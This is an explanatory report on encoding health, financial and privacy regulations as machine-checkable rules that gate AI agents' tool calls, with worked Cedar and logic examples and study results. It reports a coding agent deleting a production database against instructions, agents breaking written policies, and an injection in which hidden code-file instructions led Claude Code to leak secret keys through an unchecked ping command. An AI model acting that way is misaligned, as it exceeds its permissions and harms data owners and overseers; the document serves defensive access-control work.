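# Translating sector regulations into machine-checkable permissions for AI agents

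## What does it mean to turn a regulation into a permission that software can check?

A machine-checkable permission is a rule about access or action that is exact enough for a computer to decide, from records it can look up, whether a particular request complies. Hospitals and banks have long used such rules to control which employees can open which files. They now also give work to AI agents, and software can check each step an agent takes in their systems before it happens. Regulations, by contrast, address people and organisations, and many depend on words such as "reasonable" and "necessary", which the reader must interpret case by case. To translate a regulation (the source rule) into a permission (its encoding), somebody has to decide in advance what those words mean for every request the software will meet.

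Three kinds of regulation show the range of the task. The first is the minimum-necessary standard in US health privacy law. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must take reasonable steps to limit patient information to what is needed for a given purpose. Firms want to encode this standard because an agent with an employee's login can retrieve every record that login can access, as Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) warn in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*.

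Segregation of duties is a common rule in financial control which requires that no one person controls every step of a sensitive transaction. For example, the employee who adds a new supplier cannot also approve the payment to it. Firms want this rule encoded in software because an agent with access to both steps could finish the transaction before a second person had looked at any of it.

Data-retention law sets how long an organisation must keep records and, for some records, when it must dispose of them. eCFR's *Part 164—Security and Privacy*, the online text of the US health privacy regulation, requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years. It also requires contractors to return or destroy patient information, where feasible, when their contract ends. Firms want such dates encoded because an agent with a delete tool can clear an archive in one run, and the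 deleted records may be unrecoverable.

### One call, from the model to the database

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. For access control, it is enough to define an agent more narrowly, as a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools in a loop. The model only produces text, and some of that text is tool calls. A tool call is a request to one piece of software, with the tool's name and its arguments. The program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for finding and calling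 outside software and data sources.

Suppose a hospital's billing agent is preparing an insurance claim for a knee operation. The model proposes a call to a tool named read_record, with the patient's number and the value "all" to request the full record. The claim needs only procedure codes, dates and insurance details, but the full record might also include notes from a psychiatric consultation ten years earlier. The request hasn't reached the database yet, so the hospital can still stop it.

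The gate is software outside the model that checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, refuses it or sends it for approval. Millstone and colleagues, at the data company Redpanda, built one and formally defined its inputs: the agent, the proposed action, the resource, the arguments, and any outside facts the rules depend on, such as the time of day. A component called a connector translates the raw call into those terms, so that the gate evaluates "billing agent, read, record of patient 4471, all sections" rather than a string of characters. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, because an agent that could supply its own identity could choose one with more permissive rules.

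The gate then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person to decide. If the gate allows the call, the request goes to the database and the result comes back to the model. If it refuses, the agent receives an error and the request never reaches the database. The gate keeps a held call where the agent cannot alter it, and in Millstone and colleagues' design, it refuses the call if no authorised person answers in time. Under a policy that limits billing to claims data, the gate refuses the knee-operation call. The model can then propose a second call for the claims section alone, which the gate allows.

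Some gates also edit queries and responses. The Redpanda gate can narrow a query before it reaches the database and strip fields from the response, which suits the minimum-necessary standard better than refusing the query outright. This requires information about which fields a tool returns, which most tools do not declare. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers described their output.

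According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, where the gate sits determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. For example, a gate on read_record can't detect a database query that the same agent runs from the command line. Security engineers call the remedy complete mediation, which means that every request must pass through the gate.

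### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the gate

An easier method is to write the policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task, and rely on the model to comply. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Baracaldo's examples include a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The method is weak because the model that interprets the task and any text that comes with it must also enforce the limits. A misreading, or a hostile instruction hidden in a document, can make both fail at once.

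*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) ran agents on a simulated airline service desk with no gate and found that 66.3% of the calls that changed a record broke the airline's written policy. A looser reading of one clause about customer confirmation lowers the figure to 36.8%. The agent ran on a fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters. A larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, at 86.9%. Neither is among the leading models of late 2026, which may well comply more often.

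Millstone and colleagues compared the two methods in 3,621 trials, using four models and imitation versions of two workplace ticketing systems. Agents with six data-handling rules in their prompts exposed protected data or completed a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials. Adding the gate cut that rate to 0.2%. Redpanda runs a production version of this gate and its staff assembled the test tasks, and the gate blocks almost exactly what the test counts as failure, so a lower rate is no surprise. The fall in the share of tasks that the agents fulfilled, from 79.1% to 60.9%, is more informative. Part of that fall is work that should not have been done, since the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

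*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, concludes that engineers should treat the model the way an operating system treats any program it runs, as an untrusted component whose every request needs a check. Commercial products already follow this design. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released one in March 2026, and its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), presents the product as a way for compliance teams to set rules without changing the agent's code. Including the policy in the prompt is still useful as guidance, because a model that has the policy in its instructions is more likely to propose calls that the gate will allow.

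### One rule in words and in code

A gate needs its rules in a policy language, a programming language made for access rules. Here is a rule for the billing agent in plain words: an agent in the billing role may read the claims section of a patient's record if the patient has an open claim. In Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS developed, it could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"billing",
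  action == Action::"read_record",
  resource is PatientRecord
)
when {
  context.section == "claims" &&
  resource.open_claim
};
```

The first word, "permit", is the effect, and the alternative is "forbid". The principal is whoever makes the request, and the principal line requires them to belong to the billing role. The action line restricts the rule to one tool, and the resource line restricts it to one type of object. The "when" block adds two conditions, joined by "&&", which means that both must hold. The call's argument must be "claims", and the record must be marked as having an open claim.

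The knee-operation call asked for "all", so this rule does not match it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar denies any request that no permit rule matches, and that a single matching forbid rule overrides every permit. A privacy officer can therefore add a ban on psychiatric notes without first checking the existing permissions for conflicts. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so the gate needs additional software to ask a person. Millstone and colleagues attach notes to their Cedar rules that name the approver and the time limit.

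Policy languages leave out much of what ordinary programming languages offer. Cedar has no loops and cannot open files or use the network, which keeps each decision fast and makes it possible to analyse a set of rules mathematically before use. It is also stateless, so it evaluates each request alone, with data from a separate store. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation for agents whose actions have to follow a certain order.

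Datalog, originally a language for querying databases, can handle such cases. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses it to block an outgoing email that depends, through any number of intermediate steps, on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. The email tool and its arguments wouldn't reveal that dependence, so the gate has to record which earlier results fed into which later calls. Datalog rules can then trace those links back. The third language in common use is Rego, which is part of a general-purpose engine called Open Policy Agent. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system that compiles its own short agent policies into Rego.

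### Roles and attributes

The billing rule combines two older ideas about access. In the simplest model, an administrator lists which person may perform which operation on which object. Role-based access control replaces the person with a role, so a clerk who moves from billing to admissions gets different permissions without anyone rewriting the rules. This approach fits US health privacy law well, since HHS's *Minimum Necessary* describes the basic standard as limiting access to staff who need it "based on their roles".

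Attribute-based access control grants or denies a request based on properties of the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. These properties can include a role or an open claim. Booth and colleagues list an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, as suitable for agents, partly because its policies can change in response to events and it has delegation built in.

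Roles alone cannot express much of what privacy law requires. *A Framework for Extracting and Modeling HIPAA Privacy Rules for Healthcare Applications* (Alshugran and Dichter, 2016) derives a seven-part rule format from the regulation's text. Besides role, operation and data type, it covers the relation to the patient, the purpose, prior conditions and duties to carry out afterwards. Purpose is harder to enforce for agents, because an employee who states a false purpose can face discipline, while an agent can fill in a purpose field with whatever text gets the call through. If the gate relies on that field, the model again influences whether the call is allowed. Yu and colleagues avoid this by building their gate's facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. For the billing agent, the gate can use the open claim in the hospital's system, which is evidence of purpose that the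 agent did not write.

### From statute to data

Several layers of text lie between an Act of Congress and the refusal that the billing agent received, and different people make the choices in each. In the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), Congress gave the Secretary of Health and Human Services the power to set standards, and the Secretary used it to issue the regulation.

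The regulation leaves the main choice about what a billing clerk may see to the hospital. Each organisation must identify the people or classes of people on its staff who need patient information, the categories each of them needs, and any conditions on their access. It may not use an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary.

HHS accepts a hospital policy that opens the full record to doctors and nurses involved in treatment, with no review of each use. HHS's *Does the HIPAA Privacy Rule strictly prohibit the use, disclosure, or request* (2002) adds that an organisation with a documented policy needs no separate justification for each record. This makes the rule much easier to encode, because the gate can look up whether the policy lists the role and the purpose instead of judging whether a particular claim needs the whole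 record. But the same page carries a disclaimer that such guidance lacks the force of law, so an encoding built on it depends on the department's current reading.

Privacy officers and heads of department usually write the organisation's own policy, which replaces "reasonably necessary" with a list. An engineer, or a compliance officer with suitable software, then encodes that list as a rule. Millstone and colleagues split this job between two parties. The party responsible for the data sets the most that any agent may do, and the builder of a particular agent can only narrow that limit. AWS's product converts plain-English rules to Cedar, though how reliably it does so is a separate question.

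Even short rules go wrong at this stage. The refund example in AWS's own documentation limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its Cedar code requires an amount below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This is over-blocking, the refusal of calls that the source rule permits. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS tutorial about a clinic's scheduling agent, contains the opposite error. The stated rule allows requests for appointment slots only between 9 am and 9 pm, but the version that forbids requests outside those hours applies only when the hour is below 9 or above 21. It would not block a request at 9:30 pm, when the hour is still 21. Both are encoding errors, differences between what the source rule requires and what its encoding enforces. A gate enforces the encoding even when it is wrong, and *Agent Security is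 a Systems Problem* lists verifying that a policy captures what its writers intended as an open research problem.

Finally, the check depends on data kept by people who may never have seen the rule, such as the personnel staff who assign roles, the clinicians who label notes, and the billing staff who open and close claims. Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog system treats any fact the gate cannot derive as false, so the effect of missing data depends on whether the rule uses the fact to permit an action or to forbid it. If the claims system runs a day late, a permission that requires an open claim blocks legitimate work. A ban on psychiatric notes, however, doesn't block one that nobody has labelled as psychiatric.

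## Which kinds of rule can a check on tool calls enforce?

A check on tool calls runs between the agent's request and its execution, when it can do little except refuse the call. This limits the rules it can enforce, whatever language the policy is written in. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limit for any mechanism that watches a program step by step and stops it when the next step would break a rule.

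Such a monitor observes a single run of the program up to the present step, not what the program will do next or would have done with different inputs. It can therefore enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which are rules that are broken at a definite step, after which nothing the program does can repair the breach. A ban on reading psychiatric notes is a safety property, because the billing agent breaks it by reading them and cannot undo that later. The monitor cannot enforce a duty to give patients a copy of their record if the duty has no deadline, because an agent that has ignored the request for a year could still comply tomorrow, so no step can be identified as the breach.

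This type of monitor also cannot force an action. In Schneider's example of a sale, the monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but a seller who stops has done nothing forbidden, and the customer still does not get what they paid for.

Adding a deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because a breach now happens at a definite time. The gate still cannot enforce it, because it cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor controls from those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. The paper compares two rules with the same time limit. The first bans logins for three time units after a failed attempt, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. The second requires a delivery within three units of a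 request, and a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot prevent the tick that breaks the rule.

Monitors with more powers can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor which can suppress single actions and insert new ones can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Agent gates already suppress single calls and let the agent continue. Inserting actions is a bigger step, because software that only responds to requests does not start actions itself.

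*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) turns this theory into a checklist for legal rules. For every action that a rule mentions, an engineer must establish whether the system can report it, block it or trigger it. The paper also distinguishes plain enforcement from transparent enforcement, in which the software intervenes only when the rule would otherwise be broken. Plain enforcement is too easy to achieve, since a check that refused every tool call would enforce every prohibition.

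### Five kinds of legal rule

Legal rules fall into five kinds, based on what a gate needs to enforce them: conditions on one call, conditions on earlier events, limits on where information flows, duties to act by a deadline, and duties about judgement or manner.

A condition on a single call is the easiest kind of rule to enforce. The billing rule is one example. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposed design for legal agreements that software can partly enforce, adds value ceilings and credential expiry. The gate needs the call's arguments and the current contents of a few records, so a stateless engine such as Cedar is enough. But a $500 limit on each refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing three $400 refunds to the same customer. To cap the total, the gate also needs a record of earlier refunds.

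That makes the cap a condition on earlier events. The record can be very small. For a rule that bans sending messages after reading a file, Schneider's monitor stores only whether a read has happened. Other rules need a full log. Privacy law supplies a common example, a marketing email that requires the customer's prior consent. In a logic with operators for time, it could look like this:

```
ALWAYS ( FORALL customer.
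  marketing_email(customer) IMPLIES
  ONCE consent(customer, "marketing") )
```

"ONCE" means "at some point up to now", so a customer who consented in March and withdrew in April still satisfies the rule. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a "since" operator, which requires that the customer has consented and has not revoked it since.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of rule on simulated retail and airline service desks. Under one rule, an agent must identify the customer before it opens an order. The encoding requires an earlier call to the customer lookup, a successful result, and a match between the customer it returned and the owner of the order. The call history doesn't contain the order's owner, so the software also queries the shop's database. Enforcement raised compliance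 from 77.4% to 100% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, by about four percentage points for each model.

A stateless policy language can still enforce conditions of this kind if the surrounding software supplies the event log as data. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) encodes four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as checks on an agent's event log. The same policy was written in Rego, which keeps no state, and in a temporal logic, and the versions agreed on every event. The checks also depend on who can write to the log. In one of the paper's examples, a user claims to have consented to marketing the day before, but the monitor blocks the email because only the application's own consent form can create a consent event.

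Their monitor also has to recognise which categories of personal data a message or call contains. With perfect recognition, no attack succeeded. When the researchers added a 10% error rate in each category, up to 12% of attacks got through and false alarms reached 16%. Recognition errors like these make a log of free text weaker evidence than a log of database entries.

Some duties combine several conditions, so that every call looks lawful on its own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers three simulated agents with obligations about place, time and wording. No single type of check or pair of types stopped all the attacks, but the full combination did, with no false alarms in the tests.

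Limits on where information flows are harder to enforce. An email reveals a secret if the email would have been different had the secret been different, so checking this means comparing the actual run with runs that never took place. Schneider concluded that no monitor of a single run can enforce such a limit exactly. In practice, engineers enforce a stricter rule that implies the limit. They label sensitive or untrusted data and treat everything the model produces after reading that data as possibly affected.

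The stricter rule can block much legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which some documents contain hostile instructions. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simple prompt-based defence completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. Under a strict information-flow policy, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to 33.2%. Under a looser policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and where its arguments came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 62.5% of tasks. In a hospital, a strict policy could stop an agent that has read one psychiatric note from sending any outside email for the rest of the session, even about an unrelated invoice.

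Enforcing a duty to act by a deadline requires a clock and a system that will carry out the enforcement software's commands. Basin and colleagues (2025) use the example of erasing a person's data within 30 days of a request. Their software tracks the request and orders the deletion just before the deadline if nobody has acted. Whether the deletion is lawful at that point is a separate question of retention law. Software that could trigger any event might satisfy the consent rule by recording a consent that the customer never gave, so they let it observe consent but never create it. A scheduler also cannot help when a person must first notice that the duty has arisen. Kahani and colleagues leave the GDPR's duty to report data breaches outside their monitor, along with other duties of the organisation as a whole.

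Finally, some duties concern judgement or manner, such as the duty not to send a misleading letter. The gate can hold the letter and read it, but no record can establish whether it would mislead its reader. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves these obligations in ordinary language and lets the parties attach an exact clause about related conduct. For example, the clause could require a named employee's approval before any letter about debt goes out. The gate can then block any such letter that lacks approval, while the employee judges whether it is misleading.

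Whether a rule is of this kind depends on how much someone has decided beforehand. One example is data minimisation, the GDPR principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than its purpose needs. Basin and colleagues (2025) say that software cannot enforce it by observing individual runs. Kahani and colleagues do enforce it, by listing the data categories necessary for each purpose and blocking any call that goes beyond the list. The two positions are compatible because the monitor only checks calls against the list, and whoever wrote the list judged that it was the minimum, much as with a hospital's policy under the minimum-necessary standard.

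*Beyond Task Success* (2026) offers three tests for whether a rule belongs in a check on tool calls: the event must be observable before or as it happens, the rule must be clear enough to automate, and there must be time to intervene. According to the paper, requirements that fail on clarity or timing are often "misplaced" as runtime rules and belong in system design, later audit or human review. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) adds two more tests: the interruption must be tolerable in daily operation, and a review after the event must come too late. A hospital might therefore audit the tone of its agent's letters once a month but check disclosures before the agent makes them, because it cannot take them back.

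### Every route to the data

Even a perfectly encoded rule applies only to the calls that reach the gate. Schneider's ban on sending after reading works only if the engineer has found every way to send a message, and some may be obscure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a gap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for "ping", which tests whether another computer responds. Hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged, and looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker.

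A gate on tools and a filter on network traffic can divide the checks between them, provided that together they cover every action that matters. An agent can also break a rule in what it writes to the user. In Palumbo and colleagues' AgentDojo test, the software did not check the final reply to the user, and the few attacks that still took effect were in that reply. Similarly, a billing agent that may lawfully read a diagnosis could repeat it in a chat with the wrong person. A gate on read_record could not stop this, because the chat reply is not a tool call.

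### How much of a written policy can a gate enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure this in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). They studied what they call symbolic guardrails, which are checks that decide by fixed logic rather than by asking another model.

The study first examined benchmarks, the standard test sets on which researchers compare agents. A search of 413 candidate papers found 80 benchmarks for the security or safety of agents that use tools. Forty-nine (61%) set no rules and relied on the agent's common sense. Another 19 (24%) gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. In total, 85% stated no requirement that an agent's actions could be checked against. Seven benchmarks did, and the other five were too unclear to classify. Benchmarks reflect researchers' interests more than firms'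 practice, so the 85% figure does not show how many companies lack written rules. It does show that most of these benchmarks do not measure compliance with a written rule.

Five of the seven benchmarks had rules that applied across tasks, and all five tested agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues chose two of them for the next study: τ²-Bench, which simulates an airline's service desk, and CAR-bench, which simulates a voice assistant in a car. To cover a third field, they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. It had no rules that applied across tasks, so they generated some. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 50, and an automated hazard analysis supplied 38 more.

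The team then asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce each requirement:

- API validation compares a call's arguments with records before the call runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.
- Schema constraints reject output that does not fit a tool's declared format.
- User confirmation obtains the customer's consent through fixed code, without relying on the model to ask.
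- Response templates replace the model's wording with a prepared text after certain actions.
- Temporal logic sets conditions on the order of calls.
- Information-flow control restricts where data can go.

Of the 126 requirements, 93 (74%) were enforceable by at least one mechanism: 42 of 51 airline requirements, 17 of 18 in-car ones and 34 of 57 medical ones. API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline requirements, 65% of the in-car ones and 47% of the medical ones. Adding schema constraints, user confirmation and response templates raised coverage to 95% of all enforceable requirements. Only five requirements, all medical, needed the more demanding methods of temporal logic or information-flow control.

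The 33 requirements that no mechanism could enforce had four recurring themes. Some concerned manner, such as a neutral tone. Others banned invented information, prescribed the steps of a conversation, or depended on common sense, such as a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly asks" for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a firm can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one. For example, it could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would also refuse compensation to customers who ask for money back.

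The ban on invented information is also partly enforceable. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with 25 fixed checks. One check blocks any call containing an identifier, such as a destination code, that did not appear in an earlier tool result. It does not cover false statements to the driver that contain no identifier.

In the third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. In every condition, the system prompt contained the full policy and a language model simulated the user. When the checks were off, the software recorded each call that the checks would have refused.

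| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, 50 tasks with hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

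With the checks active, violations fell to zero in every test, which was certain in advance because the same code defines and blocks violations. The rates without checks are more useful because they measure how often a model breaks a rule that is in its instructions. GPT-5's rate on the airline test may be somewhat too low, since the researchers could not classify another 10% of tasks. Both models are now more than a year old, and the drop from 52% to 20% between them suggests that current models would break the rules even less often.

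Task success rose in all four comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant only in the in-car and medical tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because the agent receives an error with the reason and can try again. This fits the type of check they used, since an agent that has named the wrong payment method can correct it. An agent cannot undo having read an untrusted document, which may be why the strict policy on AgentDojo reduced task success so much.

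In another version of the medical test, the agent wrote its own web requests instead of choosing among eight specific tools. Violations were more common, occurring in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of those with hostile users. The eight narrower tools had prevented some violations before any rule was checked.

### What the 74% figure covers

The figure depends first on what the researchers counted. They kept 51 of the 120 sentences in the airline policy and 57 of the 88 rules in the medical policy. Some of the excluded sentences only stated facts, such as what a user's profile contains, and a few medical rules were impossible with the available tools. Others were real requirements that the agent's behaviour could not fulfil, such as a ban on storing personal information persistently. An organisation subject to such a ban must obey it whether or not an agent has a tool that could break it.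 The enforceable share of all 226 sentences and rules in the three policies is 41%. That estimate is too low because it counts plain facts as unenforced rules, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on the exclusions.

The requirements labelled "enforceable" also include some for which a check was plausible but not built. Of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, the team built checks for 23, and the benchmark already contained one. The other ten needed expert knowledge that the researchers did not have, such as the right dosage units for each drug. Counting only requirements with a working check gives 83 of 126, or 66%. Hong and colleagues call 74% a conservative lower bound because other mechanisms might cover more of the requirements. That is reasonable for the airline and in-car rules, but the medical result depends on experts who can supply the missing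 information.

The largest difficulty is that none of the three policies is a statute. The airline and in-car rules address an agent with a fixed set of tools, which is close to the best case for a gate. Most of the medical rules came from a model that was asked for verifiable ones, yet only 60% were enforceable. The count also gives every requirement equal weight, although a single duty to act reasonably can matter more than a dozen rules about formats. Legislation contains more duties that no tool call can satisfy or breach. Kahani and colleagues did work from the GDPR, but they chose four principles that can be observed in an agent's event log and set aside impact assessments, records of processing and breach reports. An organisation that starts from a statute must first write an operating policy like those Hong and colleagues tested, and an estimate like 74% applies to that policy, not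 to the statute.

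## Can the healthcare minimum-necessary rule be encoded?

A hospital can encode much of the minimum-necessary rule, because the regulation requires the hospital to write down who needs which information. Conditions that depend on why somebody wants the information are much harder to encode.

### What the rule requires

Section 164.502(b) of the HIPAA regulation, reprinted in *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026) by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to limit protected health information to the minimum necessary. The rule applies when an organisation uses the information internally, discloses it to somebody outside, or requests it from another organisation.

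The purpose itself must also be lawful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a hospital may use patient information for its own treatment, payment and operations, and may send it to an insurer for the insurer's payment activities. An encoding therefore has to check whether the purpose is allowed and whether the amount of information fits that purpose.

The amount is unrestricted in six cases, and a gate needs different information to recognise each one.

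| Exception | What a gate needs to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Disclosures to a healthcare provider, or requests by one, for treatment | The provider's status and the purpose |
| Uses or disclosures made to the patient | Proof that the recipient is the patient |
| Uses or disclosures that the patient has authorised | A valid authorisation that covers this information |
| Disclosures to HHS for enforcement | Proof that the request comes from HHS |
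| Uses or disclosures that other law requires | A lawyer's reading of that law, stored as a list |
| Uses or disclosures needed to comply with HIPAA's own rules | The rule in question, such as the data standard for insurance claims |

Some of these exceptions are easy to check. An authorisation is invalid if it has expired, if it is incomplete, or if the hospital knows that the patient has revoked it, and a program can look up all three. The last exception helps the billing agent because, according to HHS, it covers every data element that the electronic claim standard requires. The hospital can take its list of fields from that standard.

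The treatment exception covers disclosures between providers, but HHS explains that it does not cover a hospital's internal uses for treatment. An agent that sends a patient's file to an outside surgeon is exempt, but one that summarises the same file for a nurse on the ward is not. Encoding the exception as "if the purpose is treatment, allow everything" therefore removes the limit on internal uses. The error may change little for doctors and nurses, since hospital policy can give them the full record anyway. It matters more for an agent that books operating rooms, because a programmer might also label its work "treatment".

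For internal uses, the limit comes from the hospital's own list of staff classes and their needs. HHS wrote this requirement in 2000 with employees in mind, so a hospital must decide which class an agent belongs to. It can start with the role of the employee the agent works for and give the agent much less access, because a billing clerk's role covers everything the clerk does in a year, while an agent usually works on one task at a time. If an outside firm runs the agent, the hospital's contract with that firm becomes another source of rules. The contract must state the permitted uses and, with narrow exceptions, cannot authorise a use that would be unlawful for the hospital.

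Disclosures follow a different procedure. Section 164.514(d), reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, accepts a standard protocol for a hospital's routine disclosures. For all others, the hospital must write criteria and review each request individually. The same split applies to requests the hospital sends to other organisations.

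This suits a gate well, since it can allow disclosures that match a protocol and hold all other types for review. The regulation does not specify who must carry out the review, so a hospital could argue that a program applying the criteria to each request is enough. That reading would be risky because criteria for unusual requests tend to contain words such as "relevant", which a program cannot apply without further instructions.

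A hospital may also assume that a request is for the minimum necessary, if relying on the request is reasonable under the circumstances. This applies to requests from other covered organisations, from public officials and certain professionals who state that they want only the minimum, and from researchers with the right documents. A gate can check who is asking and whether the statement exists, but not whether relying on the request is reasonable.

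HHS notes that a hospital doesn't have to rely on an insurer's judgment of what is necessary, so it can encode a narrower rule, for example by accepting only listed types of request from named insurers. Without such a limit, an insurer's agent could request whole records by default and the hospital's agent could release them, without anyone at either organisation considering how much information the claim required.

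The ban on using an entire record without a specific justification is easy to encode once the justifications exist, but writing them is harder. NCVHS (2016), a committee that advises HHS, asked the department to give specific examples of when an entire record is warranted and what justification would be adequate. It also recommended that HHS require every organisation to adopt a list of criteria, a procedure for applying them and a structure for overseeing the decisions. An engineer would need much the same documents before writing any code.

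Another part of section 164.514 can be encoded almost directly. Patient information no longer counts as protected if the organisation removes 18 types of identifier, such as names and account numbers. The first three digits of a US zip code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and otherwise become 000. Ages over 89 go into a single category of 90 or older. A gate that strips these details from a response can take a statistics task outside the minimum-necessary rule. Some judgement is still needed, because the list ends with "any other unique identifying characteristic" and the organisation must not know of a way to identify someone from what remains.

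HHS has just amended the Privacy Rule, the part of the HIPAA regulation that contains these provisions. The amendment takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations then have 180 days to comply, according to Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026). HHS's 2021 proposal included a new minimum-necessary exception for care coordination and case management, according to *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, expected in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that the final version might cover disclosures involving health plans. A hospital should check the final wording before it encodes the exceptions, because a care coordination exception would make the minimum-necessary limit depend on purpose for many more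 disclosures.

Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the healthcare sector also wants HHS to support AI implementation and governance more generally and to help organisations evaluate AI tools.

### The Privacy Rule as a set of formulas

Well before AI agents existed, computer scientists were writing the Privacy Rule in formal logic so that a program could check a hospital's records against it. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, used a logic called PrivacyLFP. Earlier work had used PrivacyLFP to express every clause about transmitting information in HIPAA and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US financial privacy law.

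PrivacyLFP separates objective conditions, which a program can decide from records or by calculation, from subjective conditions, which need a person's answer. Whether somebody has the role of doctor is an objective condition. HIPAA also contains subjective conditions. For example, it lets a hospital give information to the police if the hospital believes a patient's death was suspicious, and no log of events can establish what the hospital believes.

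One of Garg and colleagues' examples is a simplified rule about sending patient information. The sender may do so only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. With longer variable names than in the original, the formula is:

```
FORALL sender, recipient, message, purpose, patient, item.
  ( send(sender, recipient, message)
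    AND purp(message, purpose)
    AND tagged(message, patient, item)
    AND attr_in(item, phi) )
  IMPLIES
  ( ( inrole(recipient, doc(patient))
      AND purp_in(purpose, treatment) )
    OR ONCE consents(patient,
         sendaction(sender, recipient, (patient, item))) )
```

The lines before "IMPLIES" limit the rule to sent messages that have a purpose label and tags showing that they contain an item of protected health information ("phi") about a patient. The lines after "IMPLIES" give the two lawful grounds for sending such a message.

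All of these conditions are objective except purp_in, which holds if the labelled purpose, such as "surgery", is a kind of treatment. Garg and colleagues assume that a person has to decide this. The purpose label and the tags count as objective because a program can read them, but the sender may have chosen the wrong label, and the tags may not match the message's content. A program can therefore decide every objective condition and still reach the wrong result.

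### What happens when the answer is unknown

Suppose a hospital sends Dr Chen a message about a patient's medication, with the purpose label "second opinion". The program can check whether Dr Chen is the patient's doctor and whether the patient consented, but not whether a second opinion counts as treatment. Garg and colleagues give such a condition a third value, "unknown", alongside true and false. The result then depends on the other conditions:

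| Recipient is the patient's doctor | Purpose is treatment | Patient consented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | False | Unknown, so a person must decide |
| False | Unknown | False | Violation |
| False | Unknown | True | Lawful |

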